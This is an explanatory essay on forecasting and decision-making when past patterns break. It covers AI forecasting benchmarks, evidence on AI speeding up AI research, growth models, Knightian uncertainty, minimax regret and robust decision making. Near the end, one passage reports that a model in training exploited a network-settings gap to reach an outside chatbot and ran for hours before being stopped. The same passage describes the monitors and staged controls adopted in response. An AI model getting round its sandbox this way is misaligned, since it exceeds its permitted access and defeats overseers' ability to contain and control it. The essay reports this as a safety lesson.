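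News can mislead models, which may be a particular problem in new situations. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested models from 2025 with and without recent news. One model correctly doubted that American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, but changed its answer after reading headlines that called such a rise likely. The newer models in Wang and colleagues' test sometimes made a similar mistake, trusting a specific but unofficial report over a more recent official statement. Search also helped them little or not at all with geopolitics, perhaps because the available coverage was mostly commentary and competing predictions. A crisis without precedent would probably produce a lot of rumour and commentary too, though no study has measured how models cope with one.

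Someone also has to decide what to ask. All of ForecastBench's questions are yes-or-no, so somebody has already identified the outcome that matters. Good Judgment reports that in its own trials, AI systems wrote ambiguous questions and relied on data that didn't exist. Wang and colleagues had more success, with 254 of the 292 questions that AI agents wrote for their benchmark being good enough to use. But many of these followed templates for regular events such as earnings reports, and writing a clear question about next quarter's earnings is much easier than thinking of an outcome that has never been recorded.

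### Questions about what a decision would change

People who ask for advice usually want to know what will happen if they do something. A *conditional* question asks for the probability of one event if another occurs, such as the chance of a recession if the opposition wins an election. Forecasting companies already offer answers to such questions but have little evidence that these forecasts are accurate. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters and expected them to improve gradually. The institute is preparing a new benchmark.

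Even a perfect answer to a conditional question can mislead a decision-maker. Suppose a weak economy makes both an opposition victory and a recession more likely, but the election result has no effect on the economy.

| Economy before the election | Chance of this state | Chance that the opposition wins | Chance of a recession, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Strong | 50% | 30% | 10% |

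The opposition wins in 55% of cases. A recession follows 46% of its wins but only 21% of its losses. Both forecasts are correct, but a voter would be wrong to conclude from them that the opposition causes recessions. Comparing cases with the same economy removes this error, because the chance of a recession is then the same whoever wins.

Alexander suggests that AI systems could do this on a large scale. Ten yes-or-no variables have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for human forecasters but manageable for an AI system. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method corrects only for variables that someone thought to include, and it needs a reliable forecast for each combination. For a policy without precedent, there may be no past cases of any combination in which the policy is in force.

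Causal forecasts are hard to score because nobody can observe what would have happened after a different decision. The institute is trying to solve this problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to measure its effect, then compare a model's forecast with the result. Alexander acknowledges that the real world is harder to forecast, but he thinks the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions might be similar in both. Freeciv's rules also stay the same, so a model could do well at this test and still fail when a decision changes the rules.

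## Forecasting change driven by AI itself

Forecasting contests mostly test predictions about a world whose patterns stay the same. AI may change those patterns, and anyone forecasting that change must deal with several kinds of novelty at once. AI systems do a larger share of research than in any earlier year, so an important input is already outside the range of past data. Economists' estimates of how much progress a given amount of effort produces date from when people did nearly all research, and they may not hold when software does it.

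Forecasts about AI can also change the outcomes they predict. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that a burst of fundamental advances in training could come as soon as 2027. He also proposed that AI companies use a shared measure of progress to pace their work. If they slow down because they believe the forecast, the burst may not come.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

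Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters and others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants assigned to four AI results that occurred.

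| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' probabilities for the four results multiply to about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' to about 1 in 500. These figures would measure how surprising the results were only if the four were independent. Faster progress in language models contributed to all of them, so the forecasters may have made one large mistake rather than four separate ones.

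Both groups overestimated progress in two climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured. Always expecting faster change would therefore have corrected the AI forecasts but made the climate forecasts worse.

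Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a rule that continued the current trend. The rule did well partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, so accuracy on these questions did not show whose long-term views to trust.

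The problem remains over shorter horizons. A researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. The following month, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that she already considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

### Disagreement about the present trend

Forecasters who want to extend the trend first have to agree on what it is. One candidate is *pretraining loss*, the measure Pachocki proposed. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a piece of text. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 0.91 means a typical p of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

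According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing major results in mathematics about 0.76. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

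These lines give very different forecasts. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to that range would take about five or six months at the new rate, but roughly three to four years at the old one.

The bend may have a less dramatic explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. The figures are compatible with this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or 0.06 a year, and the recent rate is less than three times that average. The rate should fall again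 soon if OpenAI was catching up, but not if AI is speeding up the research.

The measurements may also be misleading. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures do not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the later fall look steeper by comparison. He doubts that the bend is an artefact but acknowledges that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text.

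#### Loss and capability

Forecasters who rely only on loss curves, even accurate ones, can miss gains in what models can do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that loss does not measure.

Policy could further weaken the link between loss and capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's proposal as a series of common limits, each of which companies would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Lorica notes that a limit on loss would give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Models with the same loss would then become more capable than before. The Lucas critique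 applies here because the relation between loss and capability held while nobody had a reason to exploit the gap between them.

Broader measures of capability also give conflicting results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three of four metrics, around the time models began to reason at length before answering. On the fourth, a single straight line fitted the whole period best. That metric gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on work under such tight limits.

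#### Evidence from inside the companies

The most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in training compute did not explain the increase, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

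METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two explanations METR considered for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Outsiders cannot easily choose between these explanations because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

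A recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), another LessWrong thread, suggests a different cause. OpenAI's models roughly doubled their rate of improvement in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistance for the first doubling, since AI agents were not yet good enough. The second may therefore be the result of the same change in training, made later at Anthropic. This plausibly explains the timing, but METR had access to internal evidence that the commenter did not.

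Google DeepMind has given mixed signals about how much AI speeds up its progress. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to the news outlet Decrypt. A month later, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) reports, Kavukcuoglu described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a significant factor in the company's recent gains. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that he did not claim the process runs on its own. Both statements could be true. If each improvement has become harder to find, AI could do much of the work while the overall rate of progress stays the same.

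### Growth paths that look alike at first

Small differences in a trend matter most when progress feeds on itself. Let A be the level of technology, with A = 1 at the start, and suppose that it grows according to

dA/dt = 0.02 × A^(1 + h).

The growth rate is then 0.02 × A^h. If h = 0, it stays at 2% a year. If h is positive, each advance speeds up the next, and if h is negative, progress slows over time. The solution is A = (1 − 0.02ht)^(−1/h), or e^(0.02t) when h = 0.

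| Year | h = −0.5 | h = 0 | h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.44 | 1.49 | 1.56 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 90 | 3.6 | 6 | 100 |
| 100 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

After 20 years, technology is only about 5% more advanced with h = 0.5 than with h = 0. Even that gap doesn't help a forecaster who doesn't know the starting rate exactly, because steady growth of 2.23% a year also reaches 1.56 in year 20. Until then, it never differs from the h = 0.5 path by more than about 1.2%, and no one measures technology that precisely. Yet by year 90, steady growth reaches only about 7.5, while the h = 0.5 path reaches 100.

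The date of the explosion is equally hard to estimate. It comes after 50/h years, which is year 100 if h is 0.5, year 125 if h is 0.4, and year 83 if h is 0.6. Technology cannot become infinite, so the equation must stop applying before then, just as the law of the falling ball stops applying at the ground, but nothing in the first 20 years shows when this will happen.

In the model, for any positive h, the growth rate first doubles halfway to the explosion, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. If a fixed gain in Anthropic's capability index represents a fixed percentage gain in A, the speed-up that METR measured could be the first of these doublings. It could also be a single step to a new steady rate, as nostalgebraist suspects. A second doubling that took less time than the first would be evidence of feedback, but much of the time to prepare would have passed by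 then.

### Explosive growth or bottlenecks

The economic case for explosive growth is that investment could add AI workers as well as machines. Today, a country can double its machines by saving more, but it can't double its workers that way, so extra machines bring diminishing returns. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu explain in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) that AI able to do nearly all work would remove this limit, and that the AI workers would also produce ideas that make everything else more productive. They judge explosive growth plausible on these grounds but consider high confidence in it unwarranted.

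A narrower version concerns AI research alone. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three links. Better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The question is whether the loop is strong enough to accelerate if computing power stays fixed.

An example with invented numbers shows how finely balanced this can be. Suppose each doubling of A multiplies research effort by 1.6, but maintaining the same growth rate then takes 1.3 times as much effort. The growth rate is multiplied by 1.6/1.3, or 1.23, with each doubling, which makes h about 0.3. Now suppose researchers lack the computing power to test all their new ideas, so effort rises only 1.2-fold. The ratio drops to 0.92, h becomes about −0.1, and progress slows down.

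Davidson takes METR's findings as strong evidence about the first link, because research labour at Anthropic seems to have grown much more than he would have expected from the improvement in its models. The findings also count against the most extreme view of the second link, in which extra labour barely helps unless growth in computing power speeds up too. But a twofold speed-up cannot rule out a ceiling at several times today's pace, which Davidson finds more plausible. He concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but "could still go either way".

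#### What holds progress back

The best recent evidence for bottlenecks comes from ordinary software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan, and downloads did not rise to match. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and design, review and testing take the rest. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, a release takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77 of the old time, which allows 30% more releases. If coding took no time at all, the increase would still be only 56%.

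That gap could have other causes, such as larger releases or a delay before new code reaches users, but similar gaps appear elsewhere. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI, and one of METR's *Notes* (2026) infers that coding agents made individual researchers more than twice as productive. Output seems to rise much less than the amount of code, although a doubling is still a large effect.

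Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that when an economy needs many different inputs, the essential ones that are hard to improve limit its growth, however cheap the others become. Research may also get harder. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up the regular doubling of computer-chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

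Economists who calculate AI's effect from its known uses predict small gains. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would profitably affect about 4.6% of the economy's work over ten years, with cost savings of about 14%. Multiplying these gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7%. The arithmetic is sound for a fixed list of tasks, but the savings estimate came from studies of early language models. The method also leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of research, and the case for larger gains depends on that feedback.

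Some algorithms work much better at larger scales, which could create a bottleneck that is hard to see in historical data. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example, with invented numbers, in which a new design improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and fourfold in one that uses 100,000 times as much computing power. Because companies developed better algorithms while computing power was also growing, the record mixes the two effects, much as the climate record mixes carbon dioxide with ocean warming. A forecaster who credits the whole fourfold gain to the algorithm will overestimate progress if computing power stops growing. Davidson thinks the distortion is small, since companies probably measure their progress every few months, but he asks them to publish the data that would show it.

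Much of the dispute is between claims about different outcomes. METR measured progress on well-defined tasks in a company with unusual access to AI, while Demirer and colleagues measured finished products. AI capability could accelerate for years before economic growth did, because factories, regulators and customers adapt more slowly than software. Slow productivity statistics are therefore weak evidence against an acceleration in the laboratory, and fast laboratory progress is equally weak evidence that an economic explosion is imminent.

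### Choosing a reference class

When theory leaves a question open, forecasters often use a *reference class*, a set of past cases they consider similar. People who expect bottlenecks tend to choose earlier general-purpose technologies. Electricity and computers transformed many industries, yet long-run growth in income per person in the United States stayed at about 2% a year. People who expect an explosion often choose a much longer span of history. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Michael Kremer showed that for most of history the world's population grew faster as it became larger. He explained this with a loop in which more people had more ideas, and better technology fed more people. This loop corresponds to h = 1 in the growth model above.

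That longer history also includes a famous failed extrapolation. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted such a curve to about two thousand years of population estimates, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive. Population growth peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and has fallen below 1%. One link in the loop broke because richer families chose to have fewer children.

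Each class matches AI in some respects. Electricity spread through the economy as AI is doing, but it did not do research. Growing populations added researchers, but over centuries, and copying software does not depend on family size. Counting similarities does not settle which precedent to use, just as it did not for the inflation of 2021, when the 1970s and the late 1940s suggested different endings. Both histories are more useful as evidence about mechanisms. Population growth shows that a feedback loop can run for a very long time and still stop when people's behaviour changes, and electrification shows how long it can take to reorganise work around a new technology.

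### What an AI adviser can add

An AI adviser whose training data end before such a change will have learned the old trend. OpenAI published its loss figures only in November 2026, so a model trained earlier has to be given them or search for them. With the figures, it can fit the same two lines as Cotra and colleagues in seconds. Current data can correct an outdated starting point, much as an intercept correction does, but they don't determine the value of h.

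The adviser may also have learned people's mistakes from its training text, which contains years of forecasts that were too low and a great deal of speculation about runaway growth. It has no independent experience of either outcome. AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress, as human forecasters have, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Searching also can't make up for evidence that companies keep private. For example, an adviser working from public sources has METR's conclusions about Anthropic but not most of the data behind them.

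AI systems are more clearly useful for testing how a conclusion depends on its assumptions. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's graph of Anthropic's progress in several ways. METR had rejected the idea that a single jump explained the data. The redrawn graphs made it easy to check the user's hypothesis that progress jumped when the larger Mythos models arrived and then continued at 1.63 times the earlier rate, which fitted the data quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one.

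An adviser could do the same with the feedback loop by varying every link and reporting which ones change the answer. With the invented numbers above, progress accelerates only if each doubling of A raises research effort more than 1.3-fold, so it is most valuable to measure how much a shortage of computing power limits that rise. A single combined forecast would not show this. For example, an 80% chance of h = 0 and a 20% chance of h = 0.5 give an average of about 25 for year 90, which is far from the value on either path that year.

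## Deciding when no forecast can be relied on

Governments and companies have to act before they learn which growth path they are on, but choosing well can require much less information than forecasting well. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, for example, doesn't need to know how many millimetres of rain will fall.

### Risk, uncertainty and small worlds

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, explained why some unpredictability does businesses little harm. If a firm knows the probability of each possible loss, then over many ventures the losses become a fixed cost. The Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) illustrates this with dice, whose odds follow from their shape, and warehouse fires, whose odds are estimated from past fires. If one warehouse in 500 burns down each year and each is worth £1 million, an insurer can cover the average loss by charging £2,000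 a year per warehouse.

Knight called measurable uncertainty "risk" and kept the word "uncertainty" for the kind that can't be measured. An event without precedent is uncertain in this sense because there is no group of similar cases to count or to spread the loss across. A structural break can also turn risk into uncertainty, because a fire rate of one in 500 describes only the conditions in which the past fires happened.

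The statistician Leonard Savage offered a way to use probabilities without such records. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he proved that anyone whose choices between bets satisfy certain consistency rules acts as if they had a probability for every relevant state of the world and chose the option with the highest expected value, measured by how much they want each outcome. Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a "small world", as Binmore (2017) points out in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, though many economists treat it as the standard of rational choice in general. *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (Binmore, 2007) explains the term with two proverbs that Savage used. People in a small world can always look before they leap, but in a large one they have to cross some bridges when they come to them, because they can't consider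 every consequence in advance.

Savage's restriction follows from how he expected people to form their probabilities. As Binmore describes it, they start with snap judgements, work out what they would believe after every piece of information they might receive, and revise the judgements until all of these beliefs are consistent. Savage revised his own answers to a puzzle about gambles this way after the economist Maurice Allais showed him that they were inconsistent.

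The procedure needs a complete list of what might happen. A roulette player can write one, but nobody would expect Isaac Newton to have included the possibility that a photon might be in two places at once. A classifier has the same problem when an input belongs to a class missing from its labels.

Policy analysts use a broader term, *deep uncertainty*. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, researchers at the RAND Corporation, defined it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) as a condition in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Unlike Knight's term, it covers disagreement between people who are each confident in their own numbers. The dispute over explosive growth is an example, because economists disagree about both the feedback loop and how likely it is to accelerate.

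### Whether every choice implies a probability

Suppose an electricity grid operator has an AI model that recommends how much backup power to keep. The model was trained on decades of demand data, but new data centres and hotter summers may have changed demand patterns. The operator can follow the model fully, introduce it in stages, or wait.

| Choice | Payoff if the old pattern holds | Payoff if it breaks | Largest regret |
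|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the model fully | 100 | −200 | 200 |
| Introduce it in stages | 70 | −20 | 30 |
| Wait | 20 | 0 | 80 |

If p is the probability that the pattern holds, the expected payoffs are 300p − 200 for full reliance, 90p − 20 for stages and 20p for waiting. Waiting is best when p is below 2/7 (about 29%), full reliance is best when p is above 6/7 (about 86%), and stages are best in between.

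Bayesians, who represent all uncertainty with probabilities, reply to Knight that the operator cannot avoid having a view about p. An operator who aims for the highest expected payoff and follows the model fully is acting as if p were above 86%. Bayesians think it would be better to say so and let others criticise the number. They add that inconsistent odds can guarantee a loss. Someone who pays £0.60 for a ticket worth £1 if the pattern holds, and £0.60 for one worth £1 if it breaks, will lose £0.20 either way.

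Binmore answers that this argument assumes people must take one side or the other of every bet, and he doubts that any financier or industrialist has ever felt obliged to. Consistency also doesn't ensure accuracy. An operator who gives the pattern a 95% chance of holding and a 5% chance of breaking is consistent but may be badly wrong. Binmore doesn't object to starting probabilities that have worked well in similar situations, but a decision without precedent has no such record.

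The Bayesians are right that a choice commits the operator to a view about p, but that view can be a wide range. Choosing stages is reasonable for any p between 29% and 86%, so two engineers who put p at 40% and 80% can agree to do it despite their different forecasts. A precise probability matters only near the two thresholds.

#### Acting on an estimate as if it were certain

Bayesian reasoning also gives a reason for caution. In 1967, the economist William Brainard studied a policymaker who is unsure how strongly a policy works. Suppose inflation is 4 points above target and each unit of policy lowers it by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If the policymaker uses *a* units, the expected squared miss is (4 − 2*a*)² + *a*². A policymaker who treated the 2-point estimate as certain would use 2 units, and the expected squared miss would be 4. The best choice is 1.6 units,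 which lowers it to 3.2.

Kitagawa and Martinalli compared treating a model's estimates as certain with using a Bayesian rule in simulations of American interest-rate policy. Expected regret from treating the estimates as certain was typically almost eight times that of the Bayesian rule when each policy move surprised the public, and three times when the central bank announced its path in advance. However, every simulated economy followed the same type of model that the policymaker used, so the test covers only doubt about a model's numbers, which is milder than doubt about whether the model still applies.

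### Minimax regret and its problems

*Minimax regret*, which Savage proposed in 1951, needs no probabilities. The *regret* of a choice is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff available in the same state of the world. If the pattern holds, waiting earns 20 when the operator could have had 100, so its regret is 80. The rule picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is stages, with a largest regret of 30. A stricter rule, *maximin*, picks the choice with the highest worst-case payoff, which here is waiting.

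Minimax regret takes no account of evidence about which state is likely. If engineers had strong grounds to put p at 99%, full reliance would have an expected payoff of 97 and stages only 69, but minimax regret would still favor stages. The rule therefore suits decisions where nobody has such evidence, and it becomes wasteful as evidence accumulates.

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised a different objection in 1954, that adding an option nobody wants can change which of the others the rule selects. Suppose the operator could also sign a contract that pays 100 if the pattern breaks but loses 300 if it holds. The best payoff after a break rises from 0 to 100, so the largest regret becomes 300 for full reliance, 120 for stages and 100 for waiting. The contract's own largest regret is 400, so the rule rejects it, but the rule now selects waiting instead of stages. The merits of stages and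 waiting have not changed, so the rule is hard to defend as a principle of rational choice.

The answer also depends on which states the analyst lists. Adding a strange enough disaster can make almost any option look terrible. Minimax regret is therefore still subject to the large-world problem, though it can be a useful check. When the same option does well by regret and by expected value over a wide range of p, as stages do here, the choice depends less on any one rule.

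### Robust decision making

Real decisions have many more than two possible states. Lempert and colleagues developed *robust decision making* for such cases. It starts with a proposed plan and searches for the conditions in which the plan would fail. The analysis has five steps:

1. The parties list their goals, the available actions, the uncertainties, and one or more models that link them.
2. A computer runs each plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, without assigning probabilities to them.
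3. Software searches the results for the few conditions that best separate the plan's failures from its successes.
4. The analysts revise the plan to handle those conditions, often by adding actions that take effect only if warning signs appear, and test it again.
5. The parties compare what each plan costs with the failures it prevents, and judge whether those conditions are likely enough to matter.

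Probability enters only at the last step, when the question is much narrower. In the grid example, the parties would need to judge whether p could plausibly be above 86%, instead of forecasting demand.

The United States Bureau of Reclamation used the method with RAND for a study of the Colorado River, which supplies tens of millions of people. David Groves, Jordan Fischbach and colleagues describe the work in *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* (2013). They tested futures that combined several projections of demand with river flows from the measured record, tree rings and climate models. One goal was to keep Lake Mead, the largest reservoir, from falling below a critical level.

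The search showed that the lake was vulnerable when the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year (about 18.5 cubic kilometres) and the average over some eight-year period also fell below 13 million. The first figure is close to the average of the past century, so a fairly small lasting decline would put the lake at risk. The analysts then tested packages of measures that began only when they were needed. Saving water in cities and on farms was worth starting early in nearly every future, while some more expensive measures could wait for signs of a drier river. None of the packages removed the risk in all the driest futures.

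This application had an advantage over many unprecedented decisions because a reservoir model tracks how much water enters and leaves, and that accounting stays valid in any climate. The analysts mainly had to vary the inputs. An economy transformed by AI has no equivalent model that both sides accept. If a model had the wrong feedback loop, running a thousand futures through it would give wrong answers, and their variety might make the plan look better tested than it was.

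### Stages, triggers and the cost of delay

The case for stages depends on being able to withdraw. The payoff of −20 assumes that the operator notices the break and stops early. If the operator takes longer, or if staff have forgotten how to run the grid without the model, the loss will be larger.

| Loss from stages if the pattern breaks | Stages beat waiting when p exceeds | Full reliance beats stages when p exceeds |
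|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29% | 86% |
| 50 | 50% | 83% |
| 100 | 67% | 77% |
| 125 | 71% | 71% |

As the loss grows, the range in which stages are best shrinks, and at 125 it disappears. Under minimax regret, waiting becomes the best choice once the loss exceeds 80. Keeping the old control room staffed holds the loss near 20, though it may look like waste in a good year.

A small first stage can also fail to reveal the problem. If 1% of drivers follow a navigation app's advice to take a quiet road, the road stays quiet, and the trial shows little about what would happen if every driver took it. Some harms take years to appear. Stages are most informative when the effects appear quickly and do not depend on scale.

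#### Agreeing in advance when to stop

People who have invested in a project can find reasons to continue, so it helps to set a stopping rule beforehand. Suppose the operator's model gives ranges that should contain the actual demand 90% of the time, and the operator agrees to stop using the model if three or more of the first ten forecasts miss. If the model is working and misses are independent, the operator will stop by mistake about 7% of the time. If a change in conditions has raised the miss rate to 50%, the operator will stop about 95% of the time. Ten daily forecasts take less than two weeks, but ten quarterly ones take two and a half years, which may be too long to keep relying on a faulty model.

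MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that if AI progress consists of many modest steps, people may never agree that something serious has begun. They suggest defining the start in advance, for example as the point at which AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. That point would be hard to identify. Writing code is only part of a researcher's work, so even where AI writes most of the code, two honest observers could disagree about whether it has automated half the labour.

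Some AI companies now apply stages and triggers to their own models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's development into research, use by staff and release to the public. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, says that a model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, models train without internet access. A monitor alerts the security team and stops the job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

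An incident in September shows why it matters how quickly a model can be stopped. A model in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before it stopped. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated. According to 日本時事新聞, a central system can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This makes the last step faster but doesn't reduce the time people take to decide on the order.

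The company also sets its own standards for these reviews. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any major reinforcement-learning run continues. It adds that these documents can't easily be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. A new model may differ from every earlier one, so its reviewers can't rely on precedent the way aircraft reviewers rely on decades of similar designs.

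#### When waiting is expensive

Waiting earned 20 or 0 in the grid example, but it can do worse in a fast-changing situation. Suppose that delay lowers the operator's payoff by 50 in either state, perhaps because demand is already outgrowing the old methods. Waiting then earns −30 or −50, which is worse than acting in stages whether or not the pattern holds. However, the threshold for full reliance stays at 86%. Urgency gives the operator a reason to start acting, but no further evidence that the model can be trusted.

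### Roles for an AI adviser

"Using AI advice" covers several roles, and they require very different amounts of extrapolation.

| Role | What has to hold in the new conditions | What an error can do |
|---|---|---|
| Listing scenarios | Very little | Waste a reader's time, or leave out the scenario that matters |
| Finding flaws in a plan | Logic, arithmetic and facts that people can check | Raise a false objection, or miss a real one |
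| Recommending a choice | The model's estimate of what each option would cause | Mislead people, who can still refuse |
| Acting alone | The same estimate, and the model's ability to notice when to stop | Cause harm before anyone checks |

Listing scenarios is the safest use of an AI system because a scenario doesn't have to be probable to be worth testing. Robust decision making needs a wide range of futures, and an AI system can write hundreds in an hour, but they may not vary much. The research proposals in *IdeaTaste* suggest that models stay close to the literature they learned from, so people should add their own scenarios and treat the list as incomplete.

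Finding flaws in a plan relies mostly on rules that still hold after a change of regime. If a plan assumes that two suppliers are independent and an AI system finds that both buy from the same factory, someone can check the claim in an afternoon. The system could also calculate the thresholds of 29% and 86%, and show how they change if a blackout costs twice as much. But if a model finds no flaw, that is only weak evidence that the plan is sound.

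A recommendation depends on what each option would cause under conditions that nobody has observed. AI systems have done worse on conditional questions like this. A user can still learn from a recommendation by asking which assumption would reverse it. If the answer is "a blackout that costs more than 200", the user can focus on that number, which engineers can examine.

To act alone, a model needs all of this and must also stop reliably when it should, which is doubtful given how poorly models detect unfamiliar situations. The stakes and the speed of feedback matter as much as the novelty. It is reasonable to let a model reroute deliveries during an unusual storm, because each mistake causes a delay of only a few hours and shows up the same day. Even if its forecasts have been equally good, a model should not redesign a pension system alone, because the errors could take decades to appear.

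### Who should decide when change is fast

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI could produce a century of technological progress in under a decade, and that human institutions would struggle to keep up. They ask readers to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in a tenth of the time. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a different and much riskier course.

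MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that governments need capable AI advisers and should start building, testing and learning to use them now. When they wrote in 2025, British and American civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best models available to the public. They also hope that an AI system could earn trust by forecasting well and giving answers that people can verify, and that this trust could extend to its answers to questions that are harder to check.

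That last step is itself an extrapolation from questions whose answers are known within months to ones that nobody can check quickly. The argument about speed is stronger, but like the harm from delay in the grid example, it is a better reason to start early with limited uses than to hand over decisions.

MacAskill and Moorhouse do not want to leave every decision to future AI. Some dangers, such as a group using AI to seize power, could arrive before AI good enough to help. Some opportunities are also temporary. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed fifth of the benefits of advanced AI to a one-in-five chance of all of them, so they could agree to share while neither knows who will lead. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to agree, and better advice would come too late.

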